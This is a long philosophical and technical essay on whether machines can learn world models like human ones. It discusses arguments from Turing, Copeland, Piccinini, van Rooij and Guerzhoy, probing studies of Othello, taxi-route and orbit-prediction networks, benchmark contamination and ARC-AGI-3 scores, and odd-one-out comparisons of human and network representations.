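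Turing said he knew of no circumstances in which we could conclude that we had searched enough for laws of human behaviour and that none existed. Even the laws governing a machine's behaviour, he said, could be very hard to find. He had written a short program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict how it would respond to new numbers.

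Later writers have credited Turing with an argument, known as "Turing's Wager," that nobody could work out a mathematical model of the brain in a reasonable time. Copeland and Proudfoot reply that Turing never made this argument and that it rests on a fallacy. His short program shows that some machines are very hard to work out from their answers alone, but the claim about the brain doesn't follow, because neuroscientists can also look inside the brain.

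### Simulating a brain and being a computer

In *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, the philosopher Jack Copeland separates three possibilities that people often confuse. The brain might be a computer. It might not be a computer, but a computer might still be able to simulate it, just as one might simulate the digestion of a pizza. Or no computer might be able to simulate it. Searle holds the second view.

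The bad reason is the claim that the Church–Turing thesis guarantees such a simulation. Copeland calls this misreading the "Church–Turing fallacy." The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, for example, took Turing's results to imply that a computer with enough time and memory could produce any systematic pattern of responses. The correct answers to the halting problem form such a pattern, but no Turing machine can produce them all.

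In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, Copeland finds a similar gap in an argument by the AI pioneer Allen Newell. Newell reasoned that a universal machine can become any other system given the right instructions, so it can become an intelligent one. His conclusion follows only if intelligence doesn't depend on anything uncomputable, which Newell's opponents could deny.

Functionalism doesn't imply that a digital computer could do everything the brain does. In his 1938 doctoral thesis, Turing described machines with an extra part, an "oracle," which answers questions that no Turing machine can answer. Copeland points out that the brain could conceivably be such a machine. Functionalism would then be true, because what the parts did would matter whatever they were made of, but no digital computer could run the brain's program. The Chinese room wouldn't count against this version of functionalism,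 because a man with a rule book couldn't carry out the oracle's steps by hand.

Nobody has found an oracle in the brain, and the noise argument is some evidence against one. If only a finite number of the brain's states make any difference, a finite table could list the probabilities of what happens next in each state, and an ordinary computer could look them up. Copeland accepts that a table could reproduce any machine with a finite number of separate states, but adds that there might be no way to fill in the table except by running the machine. The argument therefore shows that a suitable program exists, but not that anyone could write it.

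In *The Church-Turing Fallacy*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini applies Copeland's warning to the claim that the brain is a computer. The mistake is easy to make. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, Piccinini describes his astonishment at finding that his own entry on artificial intelligence in a new encyclopedia stated that if Turing's thesis is correct, computers can reproduce mental processes.

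Piccinini thinks that brains compute, but in their own way. In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021), he argues that the rules neurons follow depend on features such as the frequency and timing of their signals. Neurons send separate spikes, which look somewhat like digits, but their firing rate can vary smoothly. Losing the first digit of the binary number 1001 changes nine to one, but when a neuron that fires 40 times a second misses one spike, its rate falls by only 2.5 percent.

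If this is right, a theory of the brain that treats spikes as digits is probably wrong. But a digital computer can simulate the spikes by storing the time of each one. Piccinini also regards frequency and timing as multiply realisable, so something other than a nerve cell could produce the same signals.

### Which conditions the case attacks

None of this refutes the difference condition. The case for this view doesn't imply that today's machines form their world models as people do, and Piccinini's account is a reason to think they don't.

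The case is an argument against the other two conditions. Suppose a computer simulated the woman's brain well enough to save the cup. If running the simulation counts as having the brain's process, a machine has that process, and the exclusion condition is false. If it doesn't count, a machine without the process has made the same predictions, and the dependence condition is false, at least for prediction and action. Anyone who says that machines will never match her needs both conditions to be true, so they can't defend that claim by saying that a simulation isn't the real process.

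A critic can still say that experience is part of what matters about her world model and that the simulation would have none. The dependence condition could then be true of experience even though it is false of prediction. She can also deny that a computer could simulate her brain at all. Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, so she could be right, but showing this would take a discovery in physics.

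## Whether a model like ours can be learned from data

Engineers choose the form of a network and rely on training to find the weights. So even if nothing in physics stops a computer from having a world model like that of the woman in the kitchen, training might never find weights that let the network predict as well as she does.

### What a network can represent

Given the right weights, even a simple network can imitate a huge range of functions. In 1989, George Cybenko proved a version of this result, the universal approximation theorem, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. Their network has one layer of units between its input and its output:

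g(x) = C · σ(A · x + b)

The input x is a list of n numbers, and the output g(x) is a list of m numbers. A is a table of weights with a row for each of the k units. Each unit multiplies the input numbers by its weights, sums the results, adds its own number from the list b, and applies a fixed function, σ, to the total. A second table of weights, C, combines the units' results into the output.

Landgrebe and Smith give the theorem in a general form. The function f can be any continuous function (one without sudden jumps) on a closed and bounded set of inputs K, such as the numbers from 0 to 10, and the margin of error ε can be any number above zero. If σ is continuous and not a polynomial, some choice of k, A, b and C brings g(x) within ε of f(x) for every x in K. A polynomial σ doesn't work because adding more units can't raise the degree of the result beyond a fixed limit. A sum of squares,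 for example, never has a degree above two.

Suppose a cup stays still until a push exceeds 1 unit, then slides 3 centimetres for each extra unit until it hits a wall 6 centimetres away. Let σ(z) equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Two units are enough to represent this cup exactly:

g(x) = 3σ(x − 1) − 3σ(x − 3)

A push of 2 gives 3 centimetres, and a push of 5 gives 12 − 6 = 6 centimetres. Each unit adds one bend to the graph, and a network with enough bends can closely match any continuous curve.

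Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights. It also applies only within K, so a network that matches a curve for pushes from 0 to 10 may be badly wrong about a push of 50. This restriction matters less for a robot's camera, because its pixel values have fixed limits, so every possible image lies in a bounded set.

The theorem also requires f to be a fixed function, with one correct output for each input. A push of 2 moves the cup less on a sticky table, so the network needs the table's stickiness as an input too. Landgrebe and Smith think no stable function exists for complex systems, which restates their earlier argument about distribution shift. That argument isn't a good reason to doubt that one exists for cups, since gravity and friction don't change from day to day.

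They do accept that the capacity to represent functions is not the main limit. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2026) reaches a similar view and finds that many arguments against language models are really about learning. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, argues that language models lack the world models they need. Since a large enough network could represent a world model, Guerzhoy takes the dispute to be about whether a network can learn one from text.

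### Dr Ingenia's problem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that learning must fail. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build human-like AI from examples of what people do. Each example pairs a situation, s, with a behaviour. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia can use any training method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists.

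They call Ingenia's task AI-by-Learning. Given a limit K on the length of a program and a way to draw examples from a distribution D, Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those a person might show in situation s. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random behaviour would look human. Describing a situation takes n binary digits, and the program must beat chance by ε(n). This margin can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

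Suppose 1,000 behaviours are possible when a cup is near the edge of a table, and 50 of them are human-like. A random choice passes 5 percent of the time. If n is 1,000 and the margin is 1/n, Ingenia's program has to pass only 5.1 percent of the time. The training method may fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success, like the margin, doesn't shrink too fast as n grows.

Van Rooij and colleagues claim that even this is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. If n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. At a trillion steps a second, a computer would need about 40 billion years to finish the second.

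The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw strings of n binary digits, each labeled 0 or 1, and has to say which of two cases is true. Either some fast program no longer than k gets every label right, or no program within that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. In 2022, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this puzzle is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

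Now suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could use it to solve the puzzle:

1. Treat the strings as situations and their labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Run Ingenia's method many times to get many programs.
3. Test each program on fresh strings and keep the best one.
4. If it clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

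If a perfect program exists, enough runs will almost certainly produce a program that beats chance. If none exists, no program short enough to qualify can beat chance. So a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for an NP-hard puzzle.

This is a contradiction only if we assume that no fast procedure can solve NP-hard problems, even one that uses random samples and occasionally errs. Computer scientists write this assumption as NP ⊄ BPP. It implies the better-known conjecture P ≠ NP, that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly. Most experts believe both, but nobody has proved either.

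Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in a vast number of situations. They add that building human-like AI in pieces wouldn't help, because if the pieces were easy to learn, combining them would have to be intractable. Otherwise the whole task would be easy.

### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that step 1 is the weak point. In that step, Ingenia's method receives the puzzle's labels instead of human behaviour. A method that learned quickly from human behaviour might fail on the puzzle, and then there would be no contradiction. The proof rules out only a method that can learn from any distribution, and researchers have known since the 1980s that some functions can't be learned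 from examples in a feasible time.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players' moves, for example, obey the rules. Guerzhoy also shows that the same steps lead to a false conclusion if we replace human behaviour with the labels on ImageNet, a large collection of sorted photographs. The proof would then show that learning to recognise those images is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012.

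A defender could reply that ImageNet is a task of fixed size, whereas intractability concerns how quickly the work grows as the task gets larger. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that small cases may be solvable. But the situations people deal with are limited in size too, and the theorem doesn't establish the size at which learning becomes impractical. Finding the shortest trip through many cities is also NP-hard, but mathematicians have solved very large cases.

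Guerzhoy adds that every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some patterns over others. A convolutional network applies the same small detectors to every part of an image, so what it learns from a cup on the left helps it recognise a cup on the right. This bias suits photographs but would be useless for arbitrary labels. No one knows whether some bias would suit human behaviour as well, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that one would.

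The most promising way to repair the proof may be to argue that people can follow almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so their behaviour includes some functions that are as hard to learn as the puzzle. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become much easier if the examples include the written steps. If the examples leave the steps out, the task may no longer be a sensible test. For example, neither a machine nor another person can learn to predict messages that someone has encrypted with a secret random key.

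### How children and evolution manage it

Children learn to behave like people within about twenty years. If human thought is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then a child's brain is a physical system that learns human behaviour from experience in a feasible time, and a theorem that ruled out all such systems would wrongly rule out children's brains too.

The likely explanation is that children inherit a good inductive bias, including the ability to detect faces at birth. But evolution had to find that bias. Guerzhoy argues that if producing beings with human language is intractable, and a physical process on Earth did it anyway, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such a fluke. He does mention that the fluke would be less mysterious given that only a planet where it happened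 would have anyone on it to ask about it.

A third possibility, that the world isn't one of the worst cases NP-hardness describes, seems better than either. About 10³⁰ bacteria are alive now. If that many had lived and died every day for four billion years, there would have been about 10⁴² of them, enough to try every string of 140 binary digits once. A human genome takes about six billion binary digits to write out, so evolution can't have produced us by trying every possibility. It kept partial successes and built on them, which works only where partial successes are useful.

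Defenders of the theorem can fairly say that evolution never solved AI-by-Learning, because it had no target to match and any organism that survived would do. But an engineer who wants a world model doesn't have to solve AI-by-Learning either. A robot can learn about cups directly from cups, without imitating anyone, and the proof would apply to that task only if cups could behave in arbitrary ways.

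Evolution is therefore good evidence that a search can find world models like ours. It is weaker evidence that engineers can carry out the search with the resources they have, since evolution had billions of years and a whole planet. But engineers have some advantages. For example, they can study working brains, whereas Ingenia's formal problem provides only examples of behaviour.

### Theories that run ahead of the data

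People also seem to need much less data than machines do. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, in *Theory is all you need*, estimate that a child hears about 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in five years. Large language models in early 2024 trained on about 13 trillion tokens, which are roughly words. That is about 356,000 times as many, and a person reading day and night would need more than 164,000 years to read them all. The comparison somewhat understates how much data the child gets, because she also learns by seeing and touching things, as Felin and Holweg acknowledge.

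Felin and Holweg think people differ from AI in how they reason. On their account, AI predicts from past data and so mostly imitates the past. People form causal theories that can go beyond the data or even contradict it, and then run experiments that produce new data. Felin and Holweg call the gap between what people believe and what the data support a "data-belief asymmetry."

Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896, and in late 1903 Samuel Langley's powered aircraft fell into the Potomac River for the second time. A program that predicted the next attempt from the previous ones would have forecast another failure, but the Wright brothers flew nine days after Langley's crash.

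When the Wrights' 1901 glider produced far less lift than they had calculated, they built a wind tunnel and tested up to 200 small wings. They also found that a standard figure in the lift formula was too high. Engineers used 0.005, but the brothers' measurements suggested about 0.0033. Lift is proportional to that figure, so this correction alone cut the expected lift by about a third. A program that learned only from the accepted figures would also have overestimated the lift.

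This is a good argument for experiments, but a less convincing one for beliefs that defy the data. The data also included birds and the roughly 2,000 glides Lilienthal made before his fatal one. Wilbur Wright later admitted that he had told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, but the two kept experimenting.

A program that works with probabilities can do the same. Suppose it gives a new wing a 5 percent chance of working, testing it costs 1, and success is worth 100. The test is then worth 0.05 × 100 − 1 = 4 on average, so the program should run it even though it predicts failure.

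Some machines already produce their own data. In 2017, DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without any records of human games. It started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. So a machine can learn more than human records contain, at least in a game whose rules it is given.

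Laboratory experiments are closer to what the Wrights did. In 2009, Ross King and colleagues described Adam, a robotic system for studying yeast. Adam formed hypotheses about which genes produce certain enzymes, chose experiments to test them, carried them out and used the results to plan more. King's team confirmed its conclusions by hand. But they had given Adam a model of yeast metabolism and decided what kind of hypothesis it would consider. Felin and Holweg could fairly reply that people supplied the theory and Adam filled in the details, but that doesn't show that a machine couldn't come up with the theory as well.

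### "Never," "not by this method" or "not cheaply"

Even if Guerzhoy were wrong, the intractability proof wouldn't show that machines can never have a human world model. Van Rooij and colleagues call the task possible in principle, but argue that it would take an impractical amount of computation. If each extra binary digit in a situation doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more digits in the same time.

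But Guerzhoy's objection seems right, and it leaves the much weaker conclusion that no fast method can learn from every possible kind of data, which people can't do either.

Felin and Holweg's argument supports the claim that a model like ours can't be learned by predicting a fixed record of text without ever testing anything. Even that claim is uncertain, because the record describes many experiments that people have already done. Felin and Holweg's word counts are better evidence for a weaker claim, that learning this way takes a lot of data. Language models have needed far more text than a child hears, so at least one kind of learner can manage with less.

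## What tests show about the world models machines now have

We have to test networks to know what they have learned, as opposed to what they could learn. Researchers have done this by training networks on small worlds whose rules they know completely, such as a board game, a city's streets or the orbits of planets, and comparing what the networks learned with the real rules.

### A board inside a network

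Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of her opponent's discs between two of her own, she turns them all to her colour, so a single move can change many squares. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves to predict the next move from the earlier ones. The training data contained only the names of squares, such as E3 or F4, and nothing about a board, colours or rules.

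After training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before. Memorization alone can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that opened with C5, one of Othello's four possible first moves, and its error rate on games absent from its training data was still only 0.02 percent.

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers called activations. Li and colleagues trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe got 1.7 percent of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26 percent wrong when it used activations from an untrained network.

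So the activations contained the state of the board, but the network might not have been using it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe's reading of one square switched, for example from white to black. If the network relied on this internal board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. It did, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were checked against the altered board. The method worked just as well on positions that no legal game could reach.

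Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler representation of the board in the same network. A probe needs only a weighted sum of the activations to read a square if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, rather than by colour. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) also takes the Othello experiments as evidence that language models can learn the rules of a system rather than just memorise patterns.

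### A taxi that loses its place

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, doubted that making legal moves is a good sign of a world model. They imagined a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would make a legal move more than 99 percent of the time, because the columns are hardly ever full.

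For a harder test, they took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and worked out routes on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Their networks learned to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far, without receiving the map. Some trained on shortest routes and others on random walks through the city. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest possible route for 97 percent of new trips.

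Vafa and colleagues then compared pairs of routes that reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A driver with a map knows that the possible turns from there don't depend on how she arrived. A network that always treated both routes in a pair alike would score 1. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. When the researchers tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

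The shortest-route network also handled detours badly. When the researchers replaced 1 percent of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 percent. When they replaced 10 percent, the share fell to 6 percent. The random-walk network did much better, and about half its routes were still valid when they replaced three-quarters of its turns.

The same kind of test gave mixed results for two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The network trained on championship games usually failed to treat two openings alike when they led to the same board, but the one trained on random games did well. Networks seem to learn less from expert play and efficient routes than from random moves, presumably because experts leave so many possibilities untried.

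Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, have since looked inside the random-walk taxi network and found a good map. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could tell with at least 90 percent accuracy from the activations that the taxi was there. They also replaced the code for the taxi's intersection with the code for one next to the destination. In 93 percent of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new position. When they used the code for a random intersection, it did so in only 8 percent.

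They found that the bad routes came from the way the network stores this map. It represents each intersection as a direction in a space with many dimensions. Two arrows on a sheet of paper can be at right angles, but a third has to point partly along one of them. The network fits about 4,500 intersections mostly into 244 dimensions, so on average an intersection's direction is only 48 degrees from the closest direction of another intersection. The cosine of 48 degrees is about 0.67, so a signal for one intersection also registers as a signal about two-thirds as strong for the other.

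This does little harm on short trips. Training trips started 9 moves from the destination, but half the test trips started at least 32 moves away. Late in a long trip, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, and the network may choose a turn that would be legal somewhere else. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of trips with only legal turns rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. The network could therefore have an accurate street map and still make illegal turns because it loses track of the taxi's position.

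Their result doesn't extend to the networks that learned from shorter routes. In the shortest-route network, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 percent of intersections. That network had learned to give good directions without much of a map, as Vafa and colleagues suspected.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, which made their positions easy to predict. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling cups:

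F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits would learn Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them.

Researchers trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect, and 0 is what always guessing the average would score). They then trained it a little further on 1 percent of the true forces on the planets in our solar system and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. If it had been using something like Newton's law, those few examples should have been enough.

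They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's answers. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The program did find Newton's law in the answers of a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

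*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn from data which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added small random errors during training so that the network would learn to recover from its own mistakes.

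They also limited how many earlier positions the network could use. Suppose a planet moves along a line from 10 to 12 in one step. Without any force, it would reach 14 on the next step. If it reaches only 13, a force must have held it back by 1. More generally, for short steps of length Δt,

x(next) ≈ 2x(now) − x(before) + aΔt²

where a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network with only the last two positions therefore has to work out something like the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue along it.

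The results matched this reasoning. When the network had two positions, simple probes could read the force from its activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999) and the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With 100 positions, they could read the ellipse at about 0.998 and the force at about 0.9. The network that fitted ellipses also predicted more accurately, so anyone judging by accuracy alone would have chosen Kepler's model over Newton's.

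Liu and colleagues made the problem easier by giving all their suns the same mass, so the pull on a planet depended only on its position. They also knew Newton's law when they chose to try two positions, and they didn't repeat the test of learning forces from a few examples. Their work shows that an ordinary network can represent Newton's forces, but not that a network would settle on them without help.

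People were also slow to arrive at physical laws. They moved cups away from the edges of tables for thousands of years before Newton, and most people who do it today couldn't write down his law of gravity. A network that fails to learn the law has missed something important about physics, but it may still have everything a person uses to keep a cup from falling.

### New tasks and leaked answers

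The taxi and orbit networks did badly on tasks unlike their training, as Landgrebe and Smith would expect. Both predict that machines will fail a test if developers can't train on its material and the testers keep renewing it. They argue that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material."

Taken literally, this claim is false of the Othello network trained without any games that open with C5. But its training games may have reached many of the same board positions through other moves, so the more interesting question is how machines do on tasks that are new in more than their wording.

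Scores on benchmarks, or standard tests, are a doubtful guide to the world models machines have, because the questions or answers may have leaked into the training data. This is called contamination. Landgrebe and Smith describe a study by Chunyuan Deng and colleagues, who hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. Some commercial models could guess the missing option, which is hard to explain unless the questions were in their training data.

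Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software that AI systems have to fix. The best systems scored about 80 percent. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent), including some tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

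Leaked solutions make a model look better than it is, while tests that reject correct work make it look worse. The 59.4 percent figure isn't representative of the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose problems that the model had trouble with.

Other researchers built SWE-bench Pro partly from private code, and leading models scored about 23 percent at its release. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its problems were also longer and harder, so leaked answers explain only some of the drop. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They also concede that a flawed benchmark doesn't show that models lack the ability.

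ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the kind of test they ask for. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released it in March 2026 as a set of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to find out by experiment what their actions do and what the goal is, so they must build a model of each game as they play. The score also depends on how many actions they take compared with people. The foundation says people can solve every game.

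AI systems at first scored close to zero. In the first version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the best score was 0.37 percent, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The April revision put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first, at 0.50 percent. The foundation later reported much higher scores. *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) gives 30.16 percent for a newer Anthropic model, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives 62.7 percent for OpenAI's latest model. These scores come from games the foundation hasn't made public.

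In the same September report, the foundation also gave Astra a score of 99.9 percent. A language model needs software called a harness to pass it the state of the game and carry out its moves. The foundation got the 62.7 percent with its standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and it regards this as the figure to compare with other models' scores. It got the 99.9 percent with a second harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. As The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026), the difference between the scores comes from the change of harness rather than progress over time.

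Still, if the foundation's higher figure is right, it is evidence of what machines can do. The harness is also a program, so Astra and its harness together are a machine in the ordinary sense, and by that figure they came close to a perfect score.

Landgrebe and Smith have two good replies. The first is that developers may have trained their models on similar games, which would make ARC-AGI-3 another case of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. The second is that each game runs by fixed rules, so in their terms it is a logic system and not a complex system like a conversation or a city. The first reply is weaker than it looks, because people also get better at new games by playing old ones. The second protects their claim about complex systems, but they would have to give up their broader prediction that machines will fail whenever the material is new.

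A test score can refute a claim that machines will never get beyond a certain level. If the machine that earned the score lacked the human process, the dependence condition is false for that ability. But no score can show that a machine works as people do, because different processes can give the same answers. Bubble sort and merge sort, for example, both sort a list correctly but use different steps. To compare processes, researchers have to examine the machine's internal workings, as Li and colleagues did, and then compare what they find with the human process.

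### Tracking dominoes and knowing why

Even a network with an accurate internal model might not understand what it models. Gupta and Pruthi support this with a thought experiment from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter.

In one thought experiment, a huge network of dominoes works as a computer that tests whether a number is prime. The dominoes spring back up shortly after they fall, so a chain of them can carry one signal after another, and the chains split, join and form loops. To test 641, someone puts 641 dominoes in the input chain and tips the first. A signal later runs down the "divisor" chain if the machine finds a number other than 1 and 641 that divides 641, or down the "prime" chain if it finds none.

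One domino in the divisor chain never falls, and the best explanation is that 641 is prime. A world model that tracks every domino misses this explanation. It correctly shows that the domino stayed up because its neighbour never fell, that the neighbour stayed up because the domino before it never fell, and so on back through the machine. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that tracking states and predicting what follows isn't enough for understanding.

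One could reply that the world model should include "641 is prime" as one of its states. They anticipate this reply and object that if anything can be a state, no failure of understanding could count against the theory. We would be explaining understanding by putting it into the states ourselves.

This is a fair complaint about a theorist who adds states after the fact, but researchers can test whether a particular network has a particular state. Suppose a network learns to predict which chain will fall for different numbers. Researchers could look for activations that represent whether a number has a divisor, change them, and see whether the predictions switch from one chain to the other. Li and colleagues did much the same with the colour of a disc. The experiment could fail, so it could refute the claim that the network represents primes.

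The state would also help with prediction. Someone who knows what the machine is for can tell immediately that 642 dominoes would send a signal down the divisor chain, because 642 is even, while someone who tracks only the dominoes would have to follow the whole cascade. So at least part of what Gupta and Pruthi call understanding seems to be a world model at a better level of description.

Whether a machine understands something depends on what we mean by understanding. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two programs that predict how far an object falls. One looks up stored observations and gets 83 percent of a test right. The other uses the formula d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76 percent. The first program understands falling better if understanding is the ability to answer that test correctly, but the second does if understanding depends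 on what a system represents internally, because it represents how distance depends on time.

The formula also works for times that nobody has measured. With g at 9.8 metres per second squared, it gives a fall of about 30.6 metres in 2.5 seconds, whereas a table with entries only for whole seconds has no entry for that time. The formula would therefore also do better on a wider test of ability.

Gupta and Pruthi's other cases are harder to answer this way. Someone can picture electrons jumping between orbits in Niels Bohr's model of the atom without knowing that he proposed the jumps to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies. The philosopher Karl Popper thought such a person doesn't understand the theory. A reader can also check every line of a proof and still not see why the mathematician took those steps in that order.

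A model of electrons alone wouldn't supply this knowledge, but a system could also have a model of what Bohr was trying to explain. Examiners already test students for this knowledge by asking them to justify a step or say what would have gone wrong without it, and they could ask a machine the same questions. Gupta and Pruthi don't claim that machines can't understand. But Chen and colleagues point out that some accounts of understanding also require conscious experience. An examiner's questions wouldn't settle whether a machine has that.

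## How close machine representations come to human ones

Researchers could check the Othello and taxi networks against a real board and a real street map. Nobody has a written copy of a person's world model, so researchers usually compare people with machines by testing which things each treats as alike. If only the human process could produce a model like ours, networks should give noticeably different answers from people.

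### The odd one out

One common test is to pick which of three objects is least like the other two. Whether two objects are grouped together depends on the third. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), tomato and milk go together as food if the third object is a table, but if it is wine, people may group the milk with the wine. Using the same object in many sets of three therefore reveals many of the things people know about it.

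Suppose ten people do this for every set of three from a cup, a plate, a lemon and a tennis ball. There are four such sets, and each pair of objects appears in two of them, so a pair has 20 chances to stay together. The cup and plate stay together 19 times, which gives them a similarity of 0.95. A network then does the same test with ten photographs of each object.

| Pair | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
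| Cup and plate | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Cup and lemon | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Plate and lemon | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Cup and tennis ball | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Plate and tennis ball | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Lemon and tennis ball | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The usual way to compare the two columns is to correlate them:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

For each pair, x is the similarity for people and y is the similarity for the network. Their averages, x̄ and ȳ, are both 0.33. The numerator is 0.431 and the two sums in the denominator are 0.578 and 0.983, so r is 0.57. It would be 1 if the two columns rose and fell together perfectly, and about 0 if they were unrelated.

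The single number doesn't show why people and the network differ. People mostly group the lemon with the crockery, presumably because both belong in a kitchen, while the network always groups it with the other round yellow object.

### Meaning and appearance

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, found much the same difference on a large scale. Their human data were 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about photographs of 1,854 objects. Their main network was VGG-16, a 2014 design that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. For each set of three photographs, they multiplied the network's activations for each pair number by number and added up the results. The photograph left out of the pair with the highest total was the network's odd one out.

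The similarity tables for people and the network had a correlation of 0.55. Mahner and colleagues then looked for a short list of properties that would predict each set of choices. They needed 68 for people and 70 for the network. Raters judged that most of the human properties concerned meaning, such as being food, while more of the network's concerned appearance or a mixture of the two. Properties that seemed to match also differed. The network's "animal" property, for example, was strong in pictures of cages and mesh and weak in some pictures of animals.

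People and the network also often made the same choice based on different properties. So a machine can lack part of the structure of a human model and still give the same answers as people, at least on this test.

VGG-16's bias toward appearance may come from how it was trained, not from its being a network. Mahner and colleagues found a weaker bias in CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that a network's size and design had almost no effect on how well it matched human judgments, while its training data and objective had a much larger one. They doubted that larger networks alone would close the gap.

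Language models seem to come closer. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million choices, covering the same number of objects, from language models, including some that also take images. They could predict the choices from 66 properties. People could mostly interpret these properties, which grouped objects much as people do. The results also matched activity in brain regions that respond strongly to bodies, faces and places. Du and colleagues say that the models' concepts resemble human ones in fundamental ways but are not identical.

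### Do capable networks converge?

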